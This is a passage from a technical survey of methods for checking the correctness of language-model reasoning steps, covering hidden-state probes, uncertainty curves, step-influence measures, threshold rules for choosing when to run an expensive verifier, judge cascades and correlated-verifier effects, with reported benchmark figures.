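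In *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) built a probe with fewer than 10 million parameters that estimates the probability that a reasoning step is right. They originally called it an uncertainty head. The probe passes the hidden states of the step's tokens through a small transformer, then averages the results and gives the probability. For training, they generated about 32,000 solutions to 10,800 mathematics problems. Either DeepSeek-R1 or the model that wrote the solutions labelled the steps, with access to the reference answer. Training on hidden states took about four GPU-hours. The paper gives the cost of labelling as about $200 in one place and over $2,000 in another.

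The table shows the PR-AUC for finding wrong steps written by Qwen3-8B. Semantic entropy samples ten alternatives to each step, groups them by meaning and takes the entropy over the groups.

| Signal | Three mathematics datasets | Five planning and question-answering datasets | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.129 | 0.368 | 0.278 |
| Token probability | 0.174 | 0.418 | 0.326 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.182 | 0.409 | 0.324 |
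| Best process reward model (7 billion parameters) | 0.514 | 0.595 | 0.565 |
| Best probe | 0.498 | 0.667 | 0.604 |

The signals that need no training were only slightly better than random scores. The probe, trained only on mathematics, nearly matched the reward model on mathematics and beat it on other tasks. The reference labels came from DeepSeek-R1, which agreed with human labels on 95% of a sample of mathematics steps and about 90% of steps from other tasks. The probe's lead also depends on which model generated the reasoning. On long-form reasoning by Qwen3-32B, the same reward model scored 0.613 and the probe 0.585.

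Ni and colleagues then used the probe as a weak check, calling a reward model only for steps the probe flagged as doubtful. On MATH, this avoided about 56% of the reward model calls with no loss of PR-AUC. On ProofNet, a set of university-level proofs, the same cut-off gave a PR-AUC of 0.234, compared with 0.301 when the reward model scored every step.

Simpler probes can do much worse. Zhao and colleagues trained one on the average hidden state of each step and got an AUROC of only 0.56 on GSM8K. Their method replaces parts of the network with more interpretable substitutes, traces which features influenced the output, and classifies the step from the structure of the resulting graph. It reached 0.70 on GSM8K and 0.92 on synthetic arithmetic, but they consider that it requires too much computation to be a practical verifier.

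Other probes judge answers instead of steps. Reasoning models often reach several intermediate answers before settling on one. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) divided a model's reasoning at phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively", and trained a probe to predict whether the answer in each part was right. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the probe's AUROC was 0.84 on MATH and 0.67 on logic problems. Stopping the model once the probe was confident enough that an answer was right cut token use by up to 24% without lowering accuracy.

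These probes ranked answers fairly well on unfamiliar mathematics problems, but their probabilities were less reliable. On AIME problems, the probe trained on MATH had an AUROC of 0.76, only 0.04 below that of a probe trained on AIME, but its calibration error was 0.28, compared with 0.10 for the AIME probe. A probability cut-off that works on one set of problems may therefore be badly wrong on another.

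Some of the highest scores come from tests on whole solutions, where a probe can do well partly by recognising hard problems. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) report an AUROC of 0.953 for a linear probe on Qwen2.5-3B. Agreement among five sampled answers scored 0.823, and the log-probability of the whole solution scored 0.676. The model's stated confidence helped little, averaging 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones. On the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, the probe reached only 0.737 on new problems. When the probe chose among 12 of the smaller model's solutions to the same problem, accuracy was 62%, compared with 75% for a majority vote.

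Much of what a probe detects may also be visible in the text. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems. A probe predicted whether the final answer was correct, with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier using eleven text features, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77.

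### How uncertainty changes over a solution

Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, treat a model's uncertainty over the course of a solution as a curve. At each token they calculate the entropy, p(1 − p) where p is the chosen token's probability, and an estimate of how much the prediction would vary with small changes to the model's parameters. They do this for both the next token and the model's eventual answer, which gives six curves. They describe each curve by its average level early, midway and late in the solution, its slope, and how closely it follows a straight line. A simple classifier uses the resulting 30 features to predict whether the final answer is right.

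Across five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.81 on GSM8K. On ProntoQA, a set of logic problems, it ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 and was close to chance for two models. The first 300 tokens alone gave an AUROC of up to 0.80 on GSM8K, although 300 tokens may be most of the solution for models that write briefly. Uncertainty usually fell less over incorrect solutions than over correct ones. Models differed in whether correct or incorrect solutions followed a straighter line.

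Grünefeld and colleagues compare their figure of 0.783 for Llama 3.1 8B with the 0.702 that Zhao and colleagues reported for the same model and dataset. The comparison doesn't show which method is better, because the first figure is for final answers and the second is for individual steps.

A version that needs less compute may be good enough. Classifiers that used only entropy or only p(1 − p) reached AUROCs of up to 0.78, and both measures can be computed directly from token probabilities. The parameter-based measure needs a backward pass through the model, and the curves for the eventual answer need further passes at every token.

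The curves are less useful for finding the wrong step. In one worked example, a peak coincided with the first visible error, but there were many peaks elsewhere, and the largest came at boundaries such as the heading of the final answer.

*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* tracks the model's uncertainty about the final answer from step to step. Keeping only the 73.7% of solutions in which this uncertainty fell steadily raised accuracy by 5.8 percentage points, using about 1,500 tokens per question. Selecting solutions by uncertainty at the last step alone raised accuracy by 2.2 points.

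### Confident, repeated errors

Suppose the generator almost always expands 2(3x − 7) as 6x − 7. It writes the wrong 7 with probability 0.99, so the token looks safe, and resampling the step produces the same line. If the same model acts as judge, it may approve the step every time, leaving CoT Entropy close to zero.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often signals miss such errors. They looked for questions where a model's main answer was wrong and 15 further samples all had the same meaning as that answer. As models grew larger, other errors became much rarer but these did not. The questions were about science and general knowledge, so the rates for reasoning steps could differ.

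The table gives the range of AUROC across four models and two datasets.

| Signal | Errors that vary between samples | Errors that repeat every time |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on the same model | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probes on the same model and another model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy did badly on repeated errors because it treats agreement between samples as evidence that the answer is right. The probe did better but still missed more of these errors than of other errors.

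A second model helps detect repeated errors because different models tend to repeat different ones. Llama 3.1 70B repeated Qwen2.5-14B's wrong answer on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen repeatedly gave one. Tan and colleagues gave the first model's answer to a second model, trained a probe on the second model's hidden states, and combined the probe's score with the first model's. In one test, adding a 3-billion-parameter model from a different family raised the AUROC for detecting repeated errors from 0.825 to 0.845, and adding a 70-billion-parameter one raised it to 0.879.

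### A step's influence on the answer

The generator might be equally likely to begin the fraction problem with "Let x be the numerator" or "Let n be the numerator". That choice has one bit of entropy but no effect on the answer. A confident mistake in step 5 has almost no entropy but changes the answer from 14 to 7. A system that ranked steps only by uncertainty would check the choice of variable name before the mistake in step 5.

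Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured influence by resampling. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started again from just before it. They discarded restarts whose first sentence had a similar meaning to the original, then compared the answers:

influence = Σₐ P_without(a) · log₂ [P_without(a) / P_with(a)],

where P_with(a) is the share of continuations that reach answer a when the sentence stays, and P_without(a) is the share when a different one replaces it. Suppose 80% of continuations reach 14 and 20% reach 7 when another line replaces step 5, but only 5% reach 14 and 95% reach 7 when the wrong line stays. The influence is 0.8 log₂(0.80/0.05) + 0.2 log₂(0.20/0.95), or 2.75 bits.

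They applied this to 20 solutions to MATH problems by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered earlier work had more influence than those that carried out calculations. A simpler test, which stopped the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately, ranked calculations highest. One likely reason is that an early plan can determine the answer long before the model does the calculation that produces it. The sample is small, but the results suggest that verifiers should check plans as well as calculations.

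Resampling takes far too much computation for routine use. The average solution had 144 sentences, so 100 continuations for each sentence would mean about 14,400 per solution. Two measures based on the model's attention need less computation, but they correlated with the resampling results at only about 0.2. A deleted idea can also return later in different words, so *Thought Branches* (2025) measures what happens when a sentence's content is kept out of the whole solution. Confident errors remain a problem here too, because if the generator writes the same wrong line every time, resampling provides no alternative to compare it with.

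An influential step isn't necessarily wrong, since a good plan can have as much influence as a bad one. To find harmful steps, Subhnil and colleagues sampled continuations from successive points in each wrong solution. They looked for the step from which recovery became unlikely, meaning that at that point and every later one, no more than 10% of continuations reached the right answer. This method requires knowing the right answer, so it can label training data but can't run on a new problem.

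Their probes could not reliably predict which step made a solution unrecoverable. No single probe beat a rule that guessed a late step from the solution's length alone, although an average of five probes did in one of two set-ups. The probe for final answers also missed many of these failures. With the larger model, it gave at least a 50% chance of being correct to 81% of the wrong solutions that a single step had made unrecoverable, compared with 47% of those that had remained recoverable throughout. This is a serious weakness for active verification, because checking a single step could help most in solutions that one step has ruined.

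### Choosing a signal

The choice depends mainly on what the designer can access:

- **Text only:** Ask a separate judge for several verdicts on each step and count how often they disagree. This version of CoT Entropy needs no probabilities, although it performed worse than the full version. The judge should preferably come from a different model family, to reduce the risk of shared errors. If labelled solutions are available, a classifier based on text features can first select the solutions that need this treatment.
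- **Token probabilities:** Use the lowest log-probability, or the least certain short run of tokens, to decide the order in which to check steps. It isn't reliable enough to clear the remaining steps. With labelled solutions, a classifier based on entropy curves can help decide which solutions to examine.
- **Internal states:** Train a probe on individual steps and send the doubtful ones to a process reward model or another verifier. This makes most sense when the generator will stay in use long enough to repay the cost of labelling. The probe will need new calibration data when the type of problem changes.

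With any of these signals, the system should also send a small random sample of apparently safe steps to the strong check. Otherwise, its designer won't know how many confident errors are getting through.

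## Setting the thresholds for accepting, rejecting and checking

A doubt signal gives each step a score, which the system uses to decide whether to accept the step, reject it or check it. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* derives the best rule for a calibrated score and gives an algorithm that learns the cut-offs when the score is not calibrated. Both the rule and the algorithm apply to a complete answer or to a single step judged in light of the steps before it.

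### Three actions and two error rates

The system can accept or reject based on the weak score alone, or it can run the strong check and follow its verdict. The paper treats that verdict as correct, so the system can make a mistake only when it skips the strong check. After a rejection, the generator usually tries again.

The wrong-acceptance rate is the share of wrong responses that the system accepts without a strong check. The wrong-rejection rate is the share of right responses that it rejects without one. A wrong acceptance passes an error on to the user, while a wrong rejection mainly wastes time and computation. The thresholds should keep both rates low, along with the share of responses that get a strong check.

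Many errors can get through even at a low wrong-acceptance rate if many steps are wrong, because the rate is the share of wrong steps that are accepted. If 11.2% of steps are wrong, as in the annotated set of 1,152 steps, a rate of 10% means that about 1.1% of all steps are wrong but accepted. If half the steps are wrong, the same rate means that 5% are.

### Where the two thresholds come from

Let W be the weak score, and suppose it is calibrated, so that W is also the probability that the response is right. Let a be the penalty for accepting a wrong response and b the penalty for rejecting a right one, both measured in strong checks. The expected costs are then:

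- 1 for running the strong check
- a(1 − W) for accepting
- bW for rejecting

The best action has the lowest loss, so the loss from handling the response is min{1, a(1 − W), bW}, where the terms are the losses from checking, accepting and rejecting, respectively. Checking has a lower loss than rejecting when W is above the threshold 1/b, and a lower loss than accepting when W is below the threshold 1 − 1/a. With a = 5 and b = 2, the system should reject when W is below 0.5, accept when W is above 0.8, and check in between.

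| Weak score | Cost of accepting | Cost of rejecting | Cost of checking | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3.50 | 0.60 | 1 | Reject |
| 0.55 | 2.25 | 1.10 | 1 | Check |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1 | Check |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.80 | 1 | Accept |

In the fraction problem, only step 5, with a score of 0.55, needs a strong check under these thresholds. If a wrong acceptance were considered 20 times as bad as a strong check, instead of 5 times, the upper threshold would rise to 0.95, and step 6, with a score of 0.93, would need a strong check too.

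The middle zone disappears when 1/a + 1/b is greater than 1. With a = 2 and b = 1.5, for example, the system should accept scores above 0.57 and reject those below it. Even at 0.57, acting on the weak score has an expected loss of only 0.86, which is less than the loss of 1 from running a strong check.

The paper's formula attaches penalties to the two error rates, then divides them by the shares of wrong and right responses to get a and b. Fixed penalties can therefore produce an odd policy when the difficulty changes. With 11.2% of steps wrong, a = 5 and b = 2 correspond to penalties of 0.56 and 1.78 on the rates. If those penalties stay fixed while half the steps become wrong, a falls to 1.12 and b rises to 3.55. The best policy is then to accept everything above 0.24 and never check. A designer who knows roughly how serious each kind of mistake is should therefore set a and b directly.

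### Calibration and sharpness

Suppose 65% of steps are right, and compare two calibrated verifiers using the same penalties of 5 and 2. One gives every step a score of 0.65, so the system runs a strong check on every step, at a penalty of 1 each. The other gives two thirds of the steps 0.95 and the rest 0.05. The system accepts the first group at an expected penalty of 0.25 per step and rejects the second at 0.10, without running any strong checks. The average is 0.20, a fifth of the penalty with the first verifier, solely because the second verifier's scores are sharper.

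But sharp scores are harmful if they are wrong. If only 70% of the steps scored 0.95 are right, accepting one leads to an average loss of 1.5, more than the loss assigned to a check. A designer can often correct this error by comparing scores with labels and moving the thresholds.

### Learning the thresholds during use

The algorithm in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, called Selective Strong Verification, does not assume calibration. The user chooses a target for each error rate, and the system starts with two provisional thresholds, such as 0.1 and 0.9. For each response, it does the following:

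1. It gets the weak score.
2. If the score is between the thresholds, it runs the strong check. If the score is above the upper threshold, it accepts the response, but with a small probability it runs the strong check anyway. It treats scores below the lower threshold in the same way, except that it normally rejects.
3. If it ran the strong check, it follows the verdict. Otherwise it leaves the thresholds alone and moves on.
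4. If the strong check found the response wrong, it adjusts the upper threshold, raising it if the score was above it and lowering it slightly if not. If the strong check found the response right, it adjusts the lower threshold, lowering it if the score was below it and raising it slightly if not. The thresholds can meet but never cross.

After a wrong response, the update is

new upper threshold = old upper threshold + η(I − α)/q,

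where I is 1 if the score was above the threshold and 0 if not, α is the target wrong-acceptance rate, η is the step size, and q is the probability of a strong check for a score in that region.

Take α = 0.10, η = 0.01 and a probability q = 0.1 of checking a confident case. Suppose that of 100 wrong responses, 10 score above the upper threshold and 90 fall in the middle zone. The system checks about one of the 10, which raises the threshold by 0.01 × 0.9/0.1 = 0.09. Dividing by q makes that one case count for all 10. The system also checks all 90 of the others, and each lowers the threshold by 0.001, or 0.09 in total. The increase and decrease cancel, so the threshold settles where 10% of wrong responses score above it.

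Without the random checks, a threshold that started too low might stay too low. If nearly every score were above it, the system would accept nearly everything without a strong check and get no evidence that it was accepting errors.

The paper proves that both error rates stay within a margin of their targets, whatever the problems and however poor the weak score. For N wrong responses, the margin on wrong acceptances is

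(1 + 2η/q)/(ηN) + √(2 ln(4/δ)/(Nq)) + ln(4/δ)/(3Nq),

where q is now the smallest chance of a random check and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. With the settings above and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.43 after 1,000 wrong responses, 0.11 after 10,000 and 0.03 after 100,000. A system that sees only a few hundred errors gets almost no protection from the theorem. The guarantee also covers only the average over all responses, so a low error rate on easy problems can hide a high one on hard problems.

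In the paper's tests on MATH, the final rates were much closer to their targets than the theorem guarantees. With both targets at 5%, the rates ranged from 4.3% to 5.3% across three difficulty levels. But the step sizes and starting thresholds varied between levels and targets, which suggests the researchers tuned them. Someone using the algorithm on new problems wouldn't know the best settings.

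Hajihashemi and Shen (2026) got much worse results in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* when they ran the algorithm with small verifiers of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. They used 200 to 600 problems per dataset, in blocks of easy and hard problems, with five candidate answers to each problem. The target for both error rates was 20%, but the rate of wrong acceptances exceeded it on all four datasets. On MATH, that rate reached 77% with the smaller verifier and 58% with the larger one. Both verifiers gave wrong MATH answers an average score of about 0.83, so a high score was little evidence that an answer was right.

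Their alternative keeps both verifiers, learns which to use, and combines the weak score with the share of other candidate answers that agree. Wrong acceptances on MATH fell to 16%, and accuracy rose from 69.75% with the better single verifier to 73.25%, at about 10% lower cost. The single-verifier versions didn't use agreement between answers, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing between verifiers.

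### Results on Sudoku steps and hard mathematics

The step-level experiment in *When to Trust the Cheap Check* used 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, proposed one digit at a time. For the weak check, DeepSeek-Chat estimated the probability that the digit was right. For the strong check, a program compared the digit with the puzzle's solution. When the system used only weak checks, it took the highest-scoring of several proposed moves.

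| Policy | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle | Weak checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak checks only | 33.6% | 0 | 6.00 |
| Both error targets 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 | 5.18 |
| Both error targets 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 | 5.22 |
| Both error targets 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 | 5.19 |
| Strong check on every move | 44.2% | 5.32 | 0 |

The system achieved about 90% of the possible gain with 2.87 strong checks per puzzle, a 46% reduction, and 80% of the gain with 2.06, a 61% reduction. Tightening the targets from 1% to 0.1% raised the number of strong checks per puzzle to 3.31 without solving any more puzzles. Most puzzles remained unsolved even when every move got a strong check, because rejecting a wrong digit doesn't supply the right one.

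The stricter targets worked by widening the middle zone. The thresholds ended at 0.24 and 0.80 with targets of 10%, and at 0.15 and 0.99 with targets of 5%. With the 5% targets, the system therefore accepted a move without a strong check only when the weak verifier's score was very close to 1.

The policy with 2.87 strong checks avoids 2.45 strong checks but adds 5.19 weak ones, so it saves resources only if a weak check uses less than about 47% of the resources of a strong one. In the experiment, the weak check was a call to a large language model and the strong check was a lookup in an answer key, which takes almost no computation. The results are best read as a simulation of a setting where the strong check uses a lot of resources, such as review by a person.

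In the MATH experiment, the system judged complete answers, and the strong check was GPT-4o comparing each one with the reference answer. On the hardest problems, the system reached 60% accuracy using 2 strong checks per problem, while checking every answer took 2.8 and reached 63.5%. Selective checking therefore used about 29% fewer strong checks but lost 3.5 points of accuracy, a worse trade-off than on Sudoku.

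The weak scores were less useful on the hardest problems. Their AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.74, compared with 0.88 on easy problems, and their average distance from 0.5 was 0.36 instead of 0.47. The method therefore saved least on these problems, where only 47.9% of the generator's answers were right, compared with 92.2% on the easy ones.

### Stopping a solution that is going wrong

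A simple rule would stop a solution as soon as a process reward model scored a step below a fixed cut-off, but each extra step would add to the risk of stopping a sound solution. If each step of a sound solution had an independent 2% chance of a misleadingly low score, the rule would stop about a third of sound 20-step solutions.

Calibrating the scores doesn't solve this problem, as *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) shows with a simple example. Suppose 99% of solutions score 0.005 and 1% score 0.5, and both scores are calibrated. A rule that rejects every solution scoring 0.01 or less will reject about half of the right solutions, because the low-scoring group is so large that it contains about half of them. The false-alarm rate is therefore about 50%, not the maximum of 1% that the threshold might suggest. The two figures differ because a calibrated score is the chance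 that a solution with that score is right, whereas the false-alarm rate is the share of right solutions that the rule rejects.

E-valuator turns the scores into a stopping rule with a limit on false alarms, which are cases where it stops a solution that would have reached the right answer. It needs a calibration set of finished solutions with step scores and a label for whether each final answer was right, but no labels for individual steps.

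One part of the calibration set is for learning what failure looks like. For each step number, a simple classifier takes all the scores so far and estimates the probability g that the final answer will be right. If π is the share of solutions that succeed, the density ratio is

M = [(1 − g)/g] × [π/(1 − π)].

The ratio is how many times more common those scores are among failing solutions than among successful ones. If 60% of solutions succeed and after step 4 the classifier gives a solution a 20% chance of success, the ratio is 4 × 1.5 = 6. If the classifier gives it a 60% chance, the ratio is 1 and the scores are no evidence either way.

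E-valuator uses the rest of the calibration set to choose the cut-off. For each successful solution, it records the highest ratio at any step. It then sets the cut-off high enough that, with high confidence, no more than the permitted share of successful solutions would ever exceed it. Using each solution's highest ratio accounts for checking the ratio repeatedly, however long the solution is.

The calibration set must contain at least ln δ/ln(1 − α) successful solutions, where α is the permitted false-alarm rate and δ is the chance that the cut-off fails to achieve it. To keep the overall false-alarm rate to 10%, Sadhuka and colleagues set α to 0.09 and δ to 0.01, which requires at least 49 successful solutions. With exactly 49, the system stops a new solution only if it looks worse than all of them, and with fewer it never stops any. They found that a few hundred calibration solutions were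 enough for good results.

E-valuator was tested on six datasets of mathematics and question answering. On HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several documents, the allowed false-alarm rate was 40%. E-valuator stopped 78% of failing solutions and 31% of successful ones. A fixed cut-off on the raw scores stopped 84% of failing solutions but also 60% of successful ones. Applying the same calibration procedure to the raw scores, without the density ratio, stopped 12% of successful solutions but only 36% of failing ones.

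On MATH, Sadhuka and colleagues' E-valuator used 84% of the original tokens, but accuracy fell from 57% to 49% because it stopped some solutions that would have been right. The other methods needed more than 98% of the tokens to reach similar accuracy. Losing 8 points of accuracy to save 16% of the tokens is a poor trade unless the system can do something useful with the saved tokens, such as trying the problem again, which Sadhuka and colleagues leave for future work.

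A designer could also use the alarm to request a strong check instead of stopping the solution. A false alarm would then lead to one unnecessary check instead of the loss of a right answer. The limit on false alarms depends on new problems resembling the calibration set. Selective Strong Verification can keep adjusting, but it needs strong checks throughout its use.

### How tuning on the test data flatters a system

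Trying several thresholds on a test set and reporting the best one makes a system look better than it is, because each threshold's measured accuracy is partly luck and the highest figure tends to be a lucky one. Two studies from 2026 measured the size of this effect in judge cascades, in which a cheap model judges every item and passes the uncertain ones to an expensive model. The cascades judged factual claims and pairs of answers, not reasoning steps, so the effect may differ in size for reasoning steps. Both studies used JEV, a commercial model that returns a label and a probability without writing any text, with GPT-6 Astra as the main expensive judge.

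In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, Do Rosario and Atef (2026) asked whether documents supported 495 claims. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight.

| System | Balanced accuracy | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| JEV alone | 73.27% | $0.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 73.83% | $8.93 |
| Cascade, threshold tuned on the same claims | 75.82% | $1.62 |
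| Cascade, threshold chosen on other claims | 74.10% | $2.92 |

For the last row, they repeatedly chose the threshold on four fifths of the claims and applied it to the remaining fifth. The cascade's apparent lead over GPT-6 Astra shrank from 2.0 points to 0.3, with a 95% interval from −3.9 to 4.2, and its cost rose by 80%. The threshold also varied between fits. Of 1,000 fits, 669 produced a threshold that sent 17% of claims to the expensive judge, and 253 produced one that sent 65%.

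Do Rosario and Atef also passed claims to GPT-6 Astra at random. When they passed on 31% of claims, random selection gave an accuracy of 73.4%, compared with 74.0% when they selected the claims JEV was least confident about. Selecting by confidence did better at all six shares they tried, but the sample was too small to establish a real difference. Most of the saving came from using the expensive judge less often. The cascade also approved 19.2% of unsupported claims, compared with 14.1% for GPT-6 Astra alone, a difference that balanced accuracy does not show. Both researchers disclose that they work for a company that sells claim verification.

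*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) found clearer evidence, in a larger test of 4,850 judgments, that confidence helps in choosing which judgments to pass on. Passing on those below 0.9 confidence gave 90.2% accuracy, compared with 89.0% for random selection at the same cost.

They also fixed some thresholds in advance, using 96 answer pairs, and tested them on 1,610 others. With GPT-6 Astra as the expensive judge, the chosen threshold was 0.9. The cascade scored 93.4% at 41% of the cost of GPT-6 Astra alone, which scored 92.5%. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the expensive judge, the same selection rule gave a threshold of 0.7, which gained 0.8 points on ordinary preference questions but lost 4.8 on JudgeBench, a harder set covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Only 32 of the 96 selection pairs came from JudgeBench. Choosing a threshold on separate data avoids inflating the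 test score, but the threshold can still fail if the selection data are too few or too easy.

Their rule allowed the cascade to lose up to two points relative to the expensive judge, and picked the cheapest threshold that met this limit on the selection pairs. In repeated simulations, the chosen threshold broke the limit on the remaining pairs in 40–50% of cases. A safer rule requires

average difference − 1.645 × s/√n ≥ −0.02,

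where the average difference is the cascade's accuracy minus the expensive judge's, s is the standard deviation of the difference for individual pairs, and n is the number of pairs. On one set of 100 pairs, a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly two points and so met the original limit. But its lower bound was −4.3 points, so the safer rule chose 0.95, which had lost none. With about 100 labels, the safer rule broke the limit in about 5% of simulations.

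Li and colleagues then tested this rule live on 570 new pairs, where JEV alone scored 76.1% and GPT-6 Astra scored 90.2%. The cascade also scored 90.2%, but it sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6 Astra and saved only a quarter of the cost. As with the hardest MATH problems, the savings were smaller where the weak check performed poorly.

Reasoning steps need more labels than these figures suggest. Steps from the same solution are related, so a designer should put all solutions to a given problem in either the selection data or the test data, not both. Wrong steps are also scarce, and a designer needs them to measure how often a threshold accepts errors. In the annotated set, 100 steps come from about 13 solutions and, at the 11.2% error rate, include about 11 errors. If a threshold accepts none of the 11 and the errors are independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on its wrong-acceptance rate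 is still 24%. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 wrong steps with none accepted, or about 530 labelled steps in total.

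## Running the check and repairing the answer

After deciding to check a step or an answer, a system must choose how. Each kind of check misses some errors. The table applies the main kinds to the fraction problem, in which the generator expanded 2(3x − 7) as 6x − 7 and answered 7 instead of 14.

| Check | Use on the fraction problem | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute the answer back | 7 gives 7/14, which is one half, not 2/5 | Further solutions, if the problem has more than one |
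| Test units and bounds | 2/5 is less than one half, so the denominator must be more than twice the numerator, but 14 is exactly twice 7 | Wrong answers of a plausible size, such as 10, which gives 10/23 |
| Derive the result another way | Call the numerator 2k and the denominator 5k. Then 5k = 6k − 7, so k = 7 and the numerator is 14 | A misreading of the problem that affects both derivations |
| Run code | A program tries every whole number up to 100 and finds that only 14 works | The same wrong equation in the program |
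| Formal proof | The proof checker Lean would accept no proof that step 5 follows from step 4 | A formal statement that doesn't match the original problem |
| Look up a source | No use here, because the problem contains every fact needed | Errors in the source, or a newer version of it |
| Ask a stronger model | The model expands the bracket itself and compares | Errors that both models make |

Substitution and bounds tests use little computation, but they test only the answer. A second derivation can take as long as the first. Code and formal proof are very reliable for the question they are given, so the remaining risk is that the generator produced the wrong question.

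Scientific problems often need specialised programs and published facts. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Sci-PRM* that models with search tools often attach a plausible paper title to the wrong DOI, the identifier that publishers give each paper. Looking up the DOI exposes the error. Programs that compare protein sequences or analyse molecules often take one to five minutes per run, which is too slow to check every step of many solutions. A program can also run without errors but give a misleading result because the model chose the wrong tool, entered the wrong units or misread the output. GPT-5 mini judged ordinary scientific steps reasonably well but did much worse on steps that used tools. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a process reward model to judge such steps without running the tools again. A system could use this model as the weak check and the tools as the strong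 one.

### Checks that share the generator's errors

Repeating a check helps less than its average accuracy suggests if some errors are much harder for it to catch than others. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out the effect for a system that releases an answer only if k checks all accept it. Let α be the probability that a check accepts a particular wrong answer. This probability varies between errors and is close to 1 for those the verifier can't see. If a share p₀ of answers are right to begin with, and the checks never reject a right answer, then the share of released answers that are right is

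p₀ / [p₀ + (1 − p₀)·mₖ],

where mₖ is the average of αᵏ over the generator's wrong answers.

Suppose half the answers are right and each check accepts 30% of the wrong ones on average. The table compares independent checks with checks whose verdicts on wrong answers have a correlation of 0.3.

| Number of checks | Released answers that are right, independent checks | Released answers that are right, correlated checks |
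|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.999% | 98.2% |

Correlated checks catch fewer errors than independent ones because the errors that pass the first check are mostly the ones that fool the verifier. The first check accepts 30% of wrong answers, but the second accepts 51% of those that remain and the fifth accepts 74%. If a tenth of the generator's errors always get past the verifier, no number of checks will raise the share of right answers above 90.9%. When checks also reject some right answers, adding more checks can eventually make the released answers less reliable. These figures come from a mathematical model, but they explain why Han recommends changing the verifier's model family or source of evidence instead of adding more checks of the same kind.

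Experiments support that advice. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images, without being told which model had produced each answer. The models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own, even after adjusting for differences in how lenient the verifiers were and how convincing the errors were.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared 37 models on nine sets of problems. They measured a verifier's benefit as the share of accepted answers that were right, minus the generator's accuracy. If 60% of all answers are right and 75% of accepted answers are right, the benefit is 15 percentage points. This is roughly how much accuracy a system would gain by resampling until the verifier accepted an answer. The benefit was largest when the verifier came from a different model family and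 smallest when a model checked its own work. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family.

One possible reason is that reasoning models have already checked their work. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. A second check by the same model may then find few errors that the first one missed.

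A stronger generator's mistakes can also be harder for a verifier to catch. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that weak generators often contradicted themselves, which made their solutions easy for verifiers to reject. Stronger generators made fewer of these obvious errors, and verifiers caught a smaller share of the mistakes they did make. A designer who upgrades the generator should therefore measure the verifier's performance again.

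### Using disagreement to choose what to check

An early system used disagreement between sampled answers to decide when to reason more carefully. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Derailer-Rerailer*, which they revised in 2025, first sample a few answers to each question. If the answers all agree, the system returns the answer without a check. If they differ, the system solves the problem again, one step at a time:

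1. The model writes two candidates for the next step.
2. It compares them twice, in opposite orders, because models can favour an option for its position.
3. If both comparisons favour the same candidate, the system keeps that one. If they split, it keeps both and continues each as a separate path.
4. At the end, the system returns the answer from the path with the highest total score in these comparisons.

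After step 4 of the fraction problem, for example, the two candidates might be 5x = 6x − 7 and 5x = 6x − 14. The model has to choose the better line, which is easier than judging either one alone.

The table gives average accuracy on mathematical, symbolic and everyday reasoning, with tokens per question in brackets.

| Model | One attempt | Self-consistency | Step comparison on every question | Step comparison only after disagreement |
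|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.7% (108) | 79.8% (1,732) | 80.0% (1,458) | 82.1% (592) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60.0% (132) | 66.1% (1,932) | 66.3% (1,652) | 68.1% (648) |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.5% (121) | 65.6% (1,795) | 65.8% (1,539) | 68.1% (639) |

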